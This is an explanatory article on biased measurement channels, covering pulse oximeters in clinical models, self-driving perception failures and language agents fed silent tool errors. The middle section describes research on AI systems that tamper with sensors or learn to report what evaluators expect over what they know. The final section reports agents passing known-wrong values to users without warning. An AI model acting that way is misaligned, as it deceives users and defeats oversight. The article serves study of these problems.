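A machine-learning model can often compensate for a biased input if it learns from true outcomes, such as whether a patient died. If every oximeter overstated oxygen by 2 points, the model would learn that a reading of 90% carries the risk of a true 88%, and its predictions would be as good as before. A bias that varies by situation is harder to compensate for because the model must also distinguish the situations. Otherwise it learns the average risk across them, like the program that gives everyone 10.5%.

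Other inputs may reveal the situation even when nobody records it. *Bias in vital signs?* tested how well models could identify patients' ethnicity from heart rate, breathing rate and oxygen saturation. They scored 0.72 with oximeter readings and 0.60 with values from an arterial line, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, so the oximeter's error evidently helped them identify ethnicity. Signs of poor circulation help too. *Development and validation of a bedside-available machine learning model to predict discrepancies* used 19,804 data points to predict when an oximeter would read too high, and scored about 0.70 on the same scale in later patients. Low blood pressure, low body temperature and fast breathing all went with larger discrepancies. A model that receives these measurements could learn to discount a reassuring SpO2 in a patient who looks ill, though neither result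 shows that models for other tasks do this.

Martins, Matos and colleagues (2024) carried out an early direct test in *Evaluating the Impact of Pulse Oximetry Bias in Machine Learning*. They used 163,396 pairs of SpO2 and SaO2 measurements from 34,252 intensive care patients in the United States to train two models to predict whether a patient would die in hospital. Both models had the same patients, settings and other inputs, but one received SaO2 and the other SpO2. They trained two more pairs of models in the same way to predict breathing failure and worsening organ failure over the next 24 hours.

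The researchers then sorted the cases by how far the oximeter reading was from the blood test result. The table gives the figures for deaths, taken from lead author Inês Martins's dissertation, *A Data-Driven Framework for the Assessment and Mitigation of Clinical Measurement Disparities* (2024). Recall is the share of actual deaths that the model flags. The ranking score is the chance that the model gives a higher risk to a random case that ended in death than to a random case that did not.

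| Oximeter error | Measure | Model with SaO2 | Model with SpO2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 or more points too high | Recall | 0.627 | 0.587 |
| | Ranking score | 0.738 | 0.731 |
| | Accuracy | 0.694 | 0.701 |
| More than 3 points too low | Recall | 0.649 | 0.714 |
| | Ranking score | 0.731 | 0.731 |
| | Accuracy | 0.674 | 0.648 |

When the oximeter read high, the SpO2 model flagged about 40 fewer of every 1,000 cases that ended in death. Its recall fell further for breathing failure, from 0.759 to 0.660. When the oximeter read low, it caught more deaths and raised more false alarms.

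The ranking score barely changed because, within a group of patients whose readings are all too high, the error lowers everyone's predicted risk by a similar amount. The order stays much the same, but fewer patients reach the fixed level at which the model raises a flag. Accuracy even improved slightly in this group, because most patients survive and a model that predicts survival more often is right more often. A hospital that judged the two models by ranking or accuracy would see little reason to prefer the one with the true values. Across the whole dataset, the difference was even smaller. With logistic regression, a simpler kind of model, the ranking score for deaths was 0.708 with either the true values or the wrong readings.

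Martins and colleagues expected the SpO2 model to do worse for Black patients, 3.8% of whom had hidden hypoxaemia compared with 2.8% of White patients. They found no statistically significant difference by recorded race, but their study could not have distinguished an effect of the expected size from none. Race is only a rough guide to skin tone, and the expected effect is very small. With the pooled error figures above, about 34% of Black patients' readings and 25% of White patients' would be at least 3 points too high. If recall falls by 4 points in those cases, the extra loss among Black patients as a whole is only about 0.4 points. The dataset contained 589 Black patients who died. In the logistic regression, recall for Black patients fell from 0.604 to 0.600, with a confidence interval that ran from a gain of 1.2 points to a loss of 1.9.

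The experiment shows that large overstatements cause a model to miss patients. It doesn't show how much of that harm comes from skin pigment, because sorting cases by the size of the error mixes noise with bias, and most of the large errors are probably noise. Martins also tried three statistical corrections to SpO2 before giving it to the models, but they did not reliably help. With logistic regression, they removed most of the differences in predicting deaths between the error groups but introduced new ones, and they did not help patients with hidden hypoxaemia. A parallel test with infrared thermometers found almost no difference between the twins, but it had only 2,662 pairs of measurements.

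### When the channel changes after training

A model can learn to correct for a biased input, but the correction works only while the bias stays the same. Suppose a model learns from oximeters that overstate oxygen saturation by 2 points, so it raises the alarm at a reading of 90%, which means a true 88%. The hospital then buys accurate oximeters. A patient whose true saturation is 89% used to show 91% and now shows 89%, so the model raises a false alarm. A better sensor can therefore make the system worse until someone retrains the model. If the hospital had instead switched from accurate oximeters to ones that overstate, the model would have missed patients who needed an alarm.

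Sometimes the channel breaks. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI system that answers questions about the weather from a station's reports. The station's wind gauge jams and from then on always shows "no wind". A fully capable system would stop repeating the gauge and estimate the wind from the other measurements, or from what is usual for the place. But in this example the system finds out that the gauge has jammed, and a different station provides the observations for checking its answers. If the system didn't know about the jam, it would have no reason to change its answer. It would also have no incentive to change if its score depended on agreement with the jammed gauge, because "no wind" would get full marks every time.

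### When the readings are the training target

Many systems learn by predicting a channel's readings, often because nobody has the true values to train on, so they learn the channel's bias too. Training usually penalises the squared difference between the prediction and the reading. Suppose the reading is on average 2 points above the true value in some situation. A model that predicts the true value there incurs an average penalty of 2² = 4 on top of the noise, while predicting the true value plus 2 adds no penalty, so training favours the model that reproduces the error. More data make this worse, because the model can learn more precisely when the channel is wrong and by how much. The model may well contain good information about the true value, since that helps it predict the reading, but training doesn't reward it for reporting that information.

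*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) gave its name to the problem of training a model to report what it has worked out, even when the sensors don't show it. The paper imagines a model that predicts what cameras and sensors will show. Some catastrophic futures would look fine on camera, for example because someone has tampered with it, and the model may have worked out that this will happen. As *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) recounts, the developers want a "direct translator" that reports what the model itself represents, but may get a "human simulator" that reports what a person would conclude from the limited evidence. They also can't assume that the model represents the relevant facts. *What Can Latent World Models Know?* (2026) points out that researchers have to test for this separately, because models that learn to predict sensor data never receive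 the underlying physical quantities as targets.

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) describes a small version of the problem. A model reads short computer programs in which a "robber" and a "protector" act on a vault that holds a diamond. Three measurements then record the greatest shine in the vault, the greatest hardness, and whether a printed description of the contents includes the word "Diamond". In some programs the diamond disappears and all three measurements still come out positive, perhaps because a hard rock has replaced it and another line of code has faked the other two results. A model that learns from the measurements may predict whether they will all be positive rather than whether the diamond is there. The task was easy for a model trained on the true answers, so the programs contained enough information and the obstacle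 was the training signal. Tampering differs from an oximeter's bias because the AI system's own actions spoil the measurements, but the training problem is the same.

Friedl and colleagues proved that no training method that relies only on feedback about a system's behaviour can guarantee that the system will report its own beliefs, even if all the feedback during training is right. Wherever the evaluator is right, an honest system and one that predicts the evaluator's verdict give the same answers, so the feedback cannot distinguish them. Their answers differ later, in cases where the evaluator is wrong. The theorem does not establish how often training would produce the honest system anyway.

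### Errors that leave no record

A low oximeter reading prompts a doctor to order a blood test, and a normal one usually does not. Doctors therefore find out fairly often when an oximeter understates oxygen, but when it overstates oxygen, there may never be any evidence of the error.

Unequal testing can keep a difference in risk out of the records. Suppose that 1,000 Black patients and 1,000 White patients all have an oximeter reading of 94%, and that 140 of the Black patients and 70 of the White patients have dangerously low oxygen, in line with the risks above. If doctors chose patients at random and tested them at the rates that Wong and colleagues found, 2.8% for Black patients and 5.6% for White patients, they would test 28 Black patients and 56 White patients. They would find about four cases in each group, because the Black patients have twice the risk but are tested half as often.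 Anyone who counted the recorded cases would conclude that the oximeter worked equally well for both groups, and a model trained on those records would assign both groups the same risk.

Dividing the cases by the number of tests would restore the difference, but only because the doctors in the example choose whom to test at random. Real doctors test the patients they are worried about, which distorts the rate as well (verification bias).

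Automated systems can make this worse by learning from their own logs. Suppose an agent orders a reference measurement only when a reading looks alarming. Every channel error in its log will be a false alarm, because it never checks the readings that look fine. An engineer who tunes the alarm from this log will make it less sensitive. There will then be fewer false alarms and fewer checks, and the additional missed cases will go unrecorded.

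Published rates of hidden hypoxaemia all come from patients who had a blood test, so the rate among other patients is unknown. *Clinical Outcomes Associated With Overestimation of Oxygen Saturation by Pulse Oximetry* examined covid-19 patients in 186 American hospitals, of whom 24,504 had at least one blood test within 10 minutes of an oximeter reading. At some point in their stay, 18.3% of the Black patients, 20.9% of the Hispanic patients and 13.0% of the White patients had an SaO2 below 88% with an oximeter reading between 92% and 96%. These rates are high partly because patients had nearly nine paired measurements on average, and one such mismatch was enough for a patient to be counted. Black patients in this study had their first blood test soonest, so it isn't safe to assume that doctors everywhere test them less.

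The same gap limits the best evidence on how oximeter errors affect doctors' decisions. Zhang, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Path-specific effects for pulse-oximetry guided decisions in critical care*, used two American intensive care databases to estimate how the use of breathing machines would change if Black patients' oxygen measurements followed the pattern of White patients' and everything else stayed the same. They estimated that the difference in measurement lowered the share of Black patients on a machine by only 0.21 percentage points in one database and 0.46 in the other, and lengthened their time on it by 2.3 and 7.4 hours. The researchers suggest that doctors may consider much besides the oxygen reading when they decide whether to put a patient on a machine, which would reduce the effect of a threshold.

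That is plausible, but the estimates don't isolate the oximeter's error. The "oxygen measurements" included SaO2 itself, so real differences in patients' oxygen contribute to the effect, and Zhang and colleagues note that the 7.4 hours are broadly in line with reported racial differences in end-of-life care. The analysis could also include only patients with at least one matched blood test, so doctors had a chance to see the true value for every patient in it. An overstated reading is likely to do the most harm to patients whose doctors never had that chance.

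## Do self-driving cars know when they cannot see?

Self-driving cars can detect only some of the situations in which they cannot see. Their software can often detect a dead camera or a dirty lens. It has more trouble detecting that glare or fog has hidden the car ahead, because it then registers no object, just as it would on an empty road. US investigators are examining nine crashes in which Tesla's software may have failed to detect such conditions, or warned the driver too late.

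### From the sensors to the brakes

An automated car repeats the same steps many times a second. Detection software finds objects in the sensor data and classifies each one, for example as a car or a pedestrian. Tracking software links the detections over time to estimate each object's speed and direction. Prediction software estimates each object's path over the next few seconds, and a planner brakes or steers if that path crosses the car's own. If the detection software misses an object, the planner treats the space it occupies as free.

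| Sensor | How it works | Glare | Fog and dust | Darkness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | Records light from the scene | Can wash out the image | Reduce contrast, more so with distance | Shows little beyond what lamps light up |
| Radar | Sends out radio waves and measures the echoes | No effect | Little effect | No effect |
| Lidar | Sends out laser pulses and times their return | Usually a small effect | Scatter the pulses, which shortens the range and can create false echoes | No effect |

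Radar shows only the rough outline of an object, which makes the object hard for software to identify.

In fog, a detector may find every nearby car and miss every distant one, because the contrast between an object and its background shrinks exponentially with distance. Visibility is usually defined as the distance at which only 5% of the contrast remains. If visibility is 100 metres, an object at 50 metres keeps about 22% of its contrast.

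No component has broken in this example. ISO 21448, the international standard for hazards that arise without a fault, calls the fog a triggering condition, meaning a specific condition in a driving scenario that sets off a system reaction which contributes to hazardous behaviour. The term also covers conditions that leave the system unable to prevent, or to detect and mitigate, foreseeable misuse by the driver. A triggering condition is close to what earlier sections call a situation, but it must also be able to lead to harm. Under the standard, manufacturers should search for unknown triggering conditions as well as deal with the known ones.

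### NHTSA's investigation of Tesla

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver must watch the road and take over when necessary. FSD relies only on cameras. When Tesla began to phase out radar in mid-2021, it introduced a degradation detection system, software meant to detect when the cameras' view is impaired and warn the driver.

In October 2024, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, opened an investigation into Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) system. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) describes four crashes in which a Tesla using FSD had entered an area of sun glare, fog or airborne dust. One crash killed a pedestrian, and another reportedly injured someone. The agency first described the possible defect as a failure to react appropriately to poor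 visibility, then later narrowed it to a failure to detect poor visibility and warn the driver.

On March 18, 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage of investigation. Its *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists about 3.2 million vehicles, up from 2.4 million, and nine crashes, including the one fatal crash. Investigators were also examining six other incidents that might be related.

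In the crashes that NHTSA had reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses also revealed more crashes in similar conditions, and in each of them FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

A warning just before impact is of little use to the driver. At 65 mph, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes hard, at 7 metres per second squared, needs about 104 metres to stop. The car covers that distance in 3.6 seconds at its original speed, so the driver needs at least that much warning to stop before a stationary obstacle. If the alert comes only one second before impact, the car will hit the obstacle before the driver touches the brake.

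Tesla started work on an update to the detection system on June 28, 2024, seven months after the fatal crash and one day after reporting it to NHTSA. Tesla concluded from its own analysis that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it at the time, which does not necessarily mean it would have prevented them. In March 2026 NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had received it.

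The nine crashes show that the system can fail in ordinary bad visibility, but not how often it does. The investigators started from crashes, so their sample leaves out the times the software recognised fog and the driver took over in time, as well as the times it missed the fog but the road happened to be clear. Calculating a failure rate would require counting all the times FSD encountered such conditions.

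### Crashes that the records may hide

Even the number of crashes is uncertain. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labelling prevented it from uniformly identifying and analysing all the relevant crashes. The agency believes this may have led to under-reporting during part of the period. A search for crashes in glare will miss any that nobody labelled as happening in glare, much as oximeter errors go unnoticed when nobody checks the readings.

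Outsiders have even less information. Carmakers in the United States must report certain crashes in which a driver-assistance system was active within 30 seconds of impact. *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* (Lambert, 2026) found that Tesla had blacked out the description of what happened in 99.9% of its reports, along with the software version. Tesla treats these details as confidential business information. GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota withhold almost none of their descriptions.

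Tesla accounts for about 85% of all such reports, or nearly 4,000 crashes. Lambert believes that Tesla drivers cover more miles with driver assistance than any other company's customers, so this share does not show that Tesla's system is more dangerous. Without the crash descriptions, researchers can't sort the crashes by visibility.

### What the regulator wants to know

NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), sent to Tesla on July 2, contains 24 requests. It asks Tesla to sort poor-visibility conditions into those the system recognises and drives through, those it recognises and responds to by handing control to the driver, and those it cannot recognise. For the handovers, it also asks how long the system takes to recognise the condition after it comes into view, and how long after that the driver gets an alert.

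Tesla can list conditions that FSD fails to recognise only if it has found them another way, such as through a crash investigation, a test in artificial fog or a comparison with another sensor. The agency therefore asks for test results too, including the greatest distance at which FSD can detect and classify objects in clear weather, fog, smoke and glare. It also asks how many of the detection software's training and test examples show fog, glare or airborne dust.

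In one request, NHTSA asks for the emails, test records and safety assessments behind an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us". NHTSA considers the document particularly relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system. The document is not public, so its title alone is weak evidence of what Tesla's engineers believed.

In 2024 Tesla changed the colour of its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. Even when the system correctly detects that its cameras are impaired, this helps only if the driver notices the alert. The agency also asks for any studies of how the change affected drivers.

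### Tesla's position

Tesla states on its website that FSD requires active supervision and does not make the car autonomous, which would make the driver responsible for noticing fog. But NHTSA points out that the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had exceeded the system's abilities, or that they needed to intervene. The letter also quotes public statements that could encourage drivers to trust the system in bad weather. Tesla wrote that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions". In reply to a post about the system's trouble with fog, rain and direct sunlight, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote that it "can operate in all conditions".

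Tesla also says it has solved the problem of glare. On an earnings call in April 2025, it described a breakthrough in "direct photon-counting" that, in NHTSA's summary of the claim, eliminates the degradation glare causes. The phrase appears to mean that the software uses the camera sensor's raw light measurements instead of a processed picture. This could help, because processing that makes a picture look good can discard detail in very bright or very dark areas.

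The benefit has a physical limit. Suppose each camera pixel receives about 1,000 photons from the road, and a car ahead differs from the road by 100 photons per pixel. Photons arrive at random, and their count varies by about the square root of the total, here about 32, so the car stands out. If glare adds 20,000 photons to every pixel, the difference is still 100, but the random variation rises to about 145. Software can still find the car by averaging over many pixels. But if the glare drives the pixels to their maximum value, the car and the road give identical readings, and no later processing can separate them.

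Photon counting also seems less suited to fog and dust, which scatter much of the light from an object before it reaches the camera. The agency has asked for a technical description, test results and a list of the cars that have the feature, which would show how much of the problem it removes.

### Since July 2026

Tesla's reply was due on August 12, 2026, but by early December neither a reply nor a decision from the agency appeared to be public. The agency usually completes an engineering analysis within 18 months, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*, so this one would be finished by about September 2027. If the agency finds a safety defect and Tesla does not issue a recall, a panel will consider whether to force one, according to E&E News' *NHTSA expands probe of Tesla's 'full self-driving' mode*.

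Tesla has continued to change the software. Tessie's *Version 2026.15.7* (2026), a copy of release notes on a site that tracks Tesla updates, lists an alert for residue build-up and better recovery from "degraded operation". Tessie's *Version 2026.26.6.5* describes software that keeps control during temporary degradations and recovers without the driver, which reduces "unnecessary disengagements". The notes don't specify whether these degradations include poor visibility. If they do, the change could spare drivers needless interruptions, but it would also matter more that the software correctly judges when the driver needs to take over.

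### The cost of false alarms

A manufacturer cannot simply make its detector more sensitive, because when a danger is rare, most warnings are false alarms. Suppose visibility is dangerously poor in one of every 10,000 minutes of driving, and a detector recognises 95% of those minutes but raises a false alarm in 0.5% of the others. In a million minutes, it will give 95 correct warnings and about 5,000 false ones, so fewer than 2% of its warnings will be real. Drivers may learn to ignore the warnings. A less sensitive detector would raise fewer false alarms, but it would also miss more fog.

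The agency asks Tesla for these counts and for any trade-offs Tesla observed when it tried to reduce false braking in poor visibility. Unneeded braking has also drawn complaints. On the same day as the information request, NHTSA closed a 2022 inquiry into unexpected braking in 695,000 Teslas because it had found little demonstrated hazard, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026).

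### Tempe, 2018

An attempt to avoid false alarms contributed to the first pedestrian death in a crash with an automated test car. On the night of March 18, 2018, a Volvo running Uber's experimental driving system hit Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (2019), in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, reconstructed what the software did.

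The car's sensors detected Herzberg despite the darkness, the radar 5.6 seconds before the impact and the lidar 0.4 seconds later. But the software kept switching its classification of her between a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because Uber's design did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

Each time the software reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions. A tracker needs at least two positions to calculate a speed, so the software treated her as stationary after each change. When a classification lasted long enough for the software to build up a new history of positions, it predicted that she would continue along the neighbouring lane. In the reading equation, if she was walking across the road at 1.4 metres per second and the software's figure was zero, the bias was -1.4 metres per second. At that pace a person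 crosses more than one and a half lanes in four seconds.

The software detected the danger 1.2 seconds before impact. It did not brake for the next second, because Uber had added a delay to stop false alarms from causing violent manoeuvres. Uber relied on the operator in the driver's seat to intervene, but she had been looking at her phone. The car was travelling at about 43 mph when the delay began, and it hit Herzberg at 39 mph. If the car had braked at 7 metres per second squared from the moment the software detected the danger, it would have hit her at roughly 18 mph.

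### San Francisco, 2023

On October 2, 2023, a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco, and its software misread the collision. A human driver had hit the pedestrian first and thrown her into the Cruise car's path. The Cruise car braked but still hit her. It stopped, then drove on with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph.

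Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate, and the firm published its report in January 2024 with a technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent. Just before the impact, the lidar sensors that the car used to detect objects had only the woman's raised leg in view. The software located her beside the car rather than in front of it and recorded a side collision. The car was programmed to pull over after a minor side collision to avoid blocking traffic. A camera on the left side showed her feet and lower legs throughout, but the software did not classify or track them.

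Pulling over is a sensible precaution after a minor collision, but because of a single wrong reading, the car pulled over with a person underneath it and injured them further. Cruise recalled 950 cars the following month to change how they respond after a collision.

The two crashes also show that recognising poor visibility is not enough to make a car safe. Both cars had lidar, radar and cameras, and a detector for glare or fog would not have detected a problem. The software misinterpreted what the sensors had measured.

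### Waymo's recalls

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, filed four software recalls with NHTSA in 2024 and 2025, and most of them concern errors in steps after detection. In February 2024 it recalled 444 cars after two of them hit the same pickup truck, which a tow truck was pulling backwards at an angle. The software had detected the pickup but predicted its movement wrongly. In June 2024 Waymo recalled 672 cars after one hit a utility pole in an alley. The software had assigned the pole too low a damage score.

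Waymo's recall of 1,212 cars in May 2025 is the most likely to involve perception. The cars had hit chains, gates and similar barriers, which are thin or partly open and so give the sensors little to detect. A collision alone does not show whether the software missed the chain or detected it and wrongly classified it as passable. In December 2025 Waymo recalled more than 3,000 cars because they could drive past stopped school buses. Some of the cars had slowed or stopped for the buses before driving on, so that fault seems to lie mainly in how the software decides when to proceed.

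### Which pedestrians do detectors miss?

Crash investigations examine one event at a time. To find out whether detectors systematically miss certain people, researchers test the detectors on large sets of street photographs in which humans have marked every pedestrian.

Li, Chen and colleagues tested eight pedestrian detectors this way in *Bias Behind the Wheel*. They added 20,115 age labels, 16,070 gender labels and 3,513 skin-tone labels to 8,311 images. The detectors' miss rate was about 20 percentage points higher for children than for adults, and at night it was higher for women than for men.

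In an earlier study, *Age and Gender Bias in Pedestrian Detection Algorithms*, Brandão (2019) tested 24 leading methods on a different set of photographs. All 24 also missed children more often than adults. He found no significant difference by gender.

Size may explain part of the gap. A 1.1-metre child 30 metres away appears as tall in the image as a 1.8-metre adult 49 metres away. If that is the main cause, a sharper camera would help more than adding photographs of children to the training data.

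The evidence on skin tone is less consistent. *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection* (Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern, 2019) found that detectors were about 5 percentage points less accurate for pedestrians with darker skin. Neither the time of day nor partly hidden pedestrians explained the difference. The first version of Li and colleagues' study, from 2023, reported a gap of 7.5 points, but the final version mainly emphasizes age. Skin tone is also hard to judge when a person is far away in a street photograph, which helps explain why the researchers had so few labels for it. As with oximeters, errors in those labels would make a real gap look smaller.

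All of these studies tested research models on single photographs, whereas a car's camera captures a pedestrian in many successive frames. If a detector missed someone in 40% of frames and the misses were independent, it would miss that person in ten frames in a row only about once in 10,000 times. But misses caused by a child's height or dark clothing recur from frame to frame, so extra frames don't remove them, just as averaging readings doesn't remove an oximeter's bias. We can't tell from the photographs how much of the gap remains in a moving car that also has radar or lidar.

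Track tests come closer to real driving. In January 2025, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, published tests of automatic emergency braking in three 2023 cars. Each car drove at 25 mph toward an adult-sized dummy crossing the road at night. The testers varied the street lighting and dressed the dummy in black or in clothing with reflective material, including strips like those road workers wear.

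The Honda CR-V hit the dummy in 84% of runs and the Mazda CX-5 in 88%, while the Subaru Forester avoided it in all but one. Reflective strips on moving limbs help human drivers recognise a person, but they appeared to confuse the Honda and Mazda systems. The Subaru used two cameras and the other two cars combined a camera with radar, so a second type of sensor did not guarantee a better result. Three models are too few to represent all cars, and none was driverless.

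A federal rule will require automatic emergency braking in new American cars, including for pedestrians in the dark. The regulator, NHTSA, has moved to give manufacturers two more years to comply (*Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*).

### Overall crash rates

Despite these failures, the largest driverless fleet in the United States, Waymo's, has a good overall safety record. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) compared Waymo's crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles with estimates for human drivers in the same cities. Waymo's cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 85% fewer that caused serious injury or death. The researchers work for Waymo, but they published their methods, and the company must report its crashes to NHTSA. The result is weak evidence about the safety of FSD, which uses different sensors and has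 a human driver to correct it.

A large average improvement can still leave a small group no safer. Suppose that children account for 5% of the pedestrians whom human drivers injure, and that driverless cars injure children as often as humans do. The overall reduction would still be 92% if the cars injured about 97% fewer of everyone else. This example is invented, and Waymo's cars may well be much safer for children too. To find out, researchers would need injury rates by age, clothing and lighting, and because crashes are so rare, measuring those rates would take many more miles of driving.

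## What do language agents do when a tool or data feed returns a wrong answer?

Language agents usually react when a tool returns an error message, but they often accept a plausible wrong answer. Some pass on the wrong answer even after working out the right one. In experiments, a warning or a second attempt prevents many of these mistakes, but a second attempt helps little if the tool repeats its error.

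### How a tool's result reaches the model

A developer gives the agent a list of tools that describes what each one does and what information it needs. To use a tool, the language model writes a request in a set format, which might name a weather service and a city. An ordinary program runs the request and adds the result to the model's context, the text the model reads before it writes more. The model then answers the user or requests another tool.

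An agent's context usually shows that a piece of text came from a tool, but not whether the text is true. Common agent designs and benchmarks assume that it is true, according to *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026).

Language agents can be more likely to accept a wrong result because it comes from a tool. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) presented the same wrong calculations to models as the output of a code tool, as information from the user, and as background text. The models adopted the wrong numbers much more often when they came from the code tool. For search results and document summaries, presenting the information as tool output did not have this effect.

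### Kinds of silent error

The simplest silent error is a wrong value, such as a total that is 40% too high. Another is a wrong label, which attaches a correct value to the wrong thing. In an example from *When Tools Silently Lie* (Tao and Yin, 2026), an agent asks which store had the highest revenue, and the tool returns the right amount, $450,000, with the wrong store's name. The agent can't detect this error by checking whether the amount is reasonable.

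A stale record gives a value that was correct earlier. For example, a price feed that runs 15 minutes late reads $1.50 too high when the price is falling by 10 cents a minute, and $1.50 too low when the price is rising at the same rate. The feed is correct when the price is steady. This bias depends on the situation, and it averages close to zero over a month with as many rises as falls.

Finally, a search tool can return passages that look relevant but support a wrong conclusion.

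After a silent error, the agent still pursues the user's goal, but with a false fact. These errors differ from prompt injections, in which an attacker hides an instruction in the text a tool returns, such as one to email the user's files to a stranger. A filter that removes instructions from tool results may stop an injection, but it won't catch a wrong number.

### The broken calculator

In *Tools Fail*, Sun, Min and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of silent errors. They gave five models 300 arithmetic problems, such as 9 × (20 + 7), along with the output of a broken calculator. The output had a wrong digit, the wrong number of digits or the wrong sign. The models often copied the wrong answer and invented a justification for it. Their accuracy was as much as 47% lower than with no calculator.

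Models were more accurate when given a short warning that began "The tool can sometimes give incorrect answers" and asked them to verify the output. When the models also reasoned step by step, the warning raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 46% to 81% and Command-R+'s from 60% to 84%. GPT-4 already caught most of the errors, so its accuracy rose only from 86% to 89%.

In another test, the models only had to accept or reject each output, and half of the outputs were now correct. GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 judged more than 90% of the outputs correctly in most versions of this test. Whether a model rejected a wrong output depended more on how many characters differed from the correct answer than on the size of the numerical error. All five models were much worse at spotting errors in answers above a million.

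Naturally occurring errors were harder to catch. In a simulated household, an object detector sometimes mistook one object for another, such as a tomato for an apple. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 received the image and the detector's output, and had to decide whether to accept that output. Their best score was 69 out of 100 on a measure that penalises both missed errors and false alarms.

### Noticing an error in the middle of a task

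Sun and colleagues gave the model a single result to examine, whereas Kraishan studied agents that had to notice a fault during a longer task. He took 24 tasks from a standard benchmark. The tasks were set in simulated environments such as a file system, a travel booking service and a share-trading account. In most trials, he introduced one fault that occurred once: a timeout, a missing tool, a renamed parameter or a wrong value. The other trials had no fault. He tested a reasoning version and an ordinary version of each of three models, Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek and Qwen3, in 1,920 trials. He left out 226 trials in which the planned fault never occurred, usually because the agent didn't use the tool in question.

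Agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials where the tool returned an explicit error message and 58.8% of trials where it returned a wrong value. The rate was almost the same for all three kinds of explicit error, although they call for different responses. Agents also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials where the tool worked correctly, so some of their reactions to wrong values probably had nothing to do with the error. If agents would have objected to 26.8% of results anyway, wrong values prompted a reaction in about 44% of the remaining trials, and explicit errors did so in about 88%.

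These figures depend on a language model, which judged what each agent wrote without knowing which trials had a fault. Kraishan judged 92 of the trials himself and agreed with the model on 85.9% of them. Corrected for chance agreement, the score is 0.69, where 1 is perfect. This agreement is good enough to support a gap of more than 30 points. However, an agent that noticed an error but didn't mention it counted as having missed it.

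The effect on the outcome is less clear. Kraishan counted an agent as having recovered if it left the simulated environment in the same state as a fault-free run by the same model. Because agents behave differently from run to run, two fault-free runs matched only 63.3% of the time. Runs with a wrong value matched 60.4% of the time, which is within ordinary variation, and runs with a missing tool matched 39.9% of the time.

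Wrong values can still do harm. An agent that repeats a wrong account balance to the user changes nothing in the environment, so the measure can count this as a recovery.

### Wrong answers that replace right ones

An agent that accepts a wrong value may have had no way to know it was wrong. Yang and colleagues therefore also measured how often models adopted a wrong result on questions they could answer correctly without the tool. They tested 14 models with three tools: they rewrote search results to support a wrong answer, inserted false claims into document summaries, and altered every number that a code tool printed. The table gives the averages for plausible errors.

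| Tool | Wrong result adopted | Wrong result adopted when the model could answer alone |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Document summaries by another model | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Code tool for arithmetic | 35.5% | 33.5% |

Even when the search results contained an unrelated answer, such as "11" for the name of Germany's chancellor, the models repeated it 12.6% of the time.

The models differed most in arithmetic. Four GPT models solved 85% to 94% of the problems unaided, but adopted the tool's wrong result on 49% to 60% of the problems they could solve. Gemini 3.7 Flash did so on only 7%. No model resisted wrong results from all three tools.

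The researchers also gave a subset of the search questions to four more capable models, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6, and each adopted the wrong answer about half the time. On questions they had answered correctly without searching, the rate was 33% to 40%. These are among the strongest models in published tests of silent errors. Their developers have since released more capable models, but no comparable results for those appear to be public.

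Agents sometimes detected the problem. They often made more tool calls when the results were wrong, and their written reasoning sometimes questioned a result and even stated the correct value. But they still gave the user the wrong value, rarely with any warning. Kraishan's method might count such an agent as having noticed the error, while Yang and colleagues count it as having adopted the wrong answer.

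Errors also compound when a task requires several tools. In 54 tasks that required looking up a fact and then using it in a calculation, accuracy fell from above 98% when the tools returned correct results to between 20% and 26% when both returned wrong ones.

### When it makes sense to trust the tool

A model can be right to adopt a tool's answer over its own, even if this policy sometimes fails. Without searching, the 14 models answered about 55% of the search questions correctly. If a normal search tool is right 95% of the time and its errors are independent of the model's, then when the two disagree, the tool is right in about 90% of cases, the model is right in about 6%, and both are wrong in the rest. A model that always kept its own answer would do much worse. The experiment included a wrong answer in every search, so it measures the harm this policy does when the tool fails, not how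 often the policy fails in ordinary use.

The best response to the same search result can change if the agent knows that the tool is unreliable in that situation. If the tool is right only 30% of the time for some type of question, the model is right in about 46% of disagreements and the tool in about 16%. Whichever answer the agent chooses, it could tell the user that the model and the tool disagreed.

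### Why some warnings work and others don't

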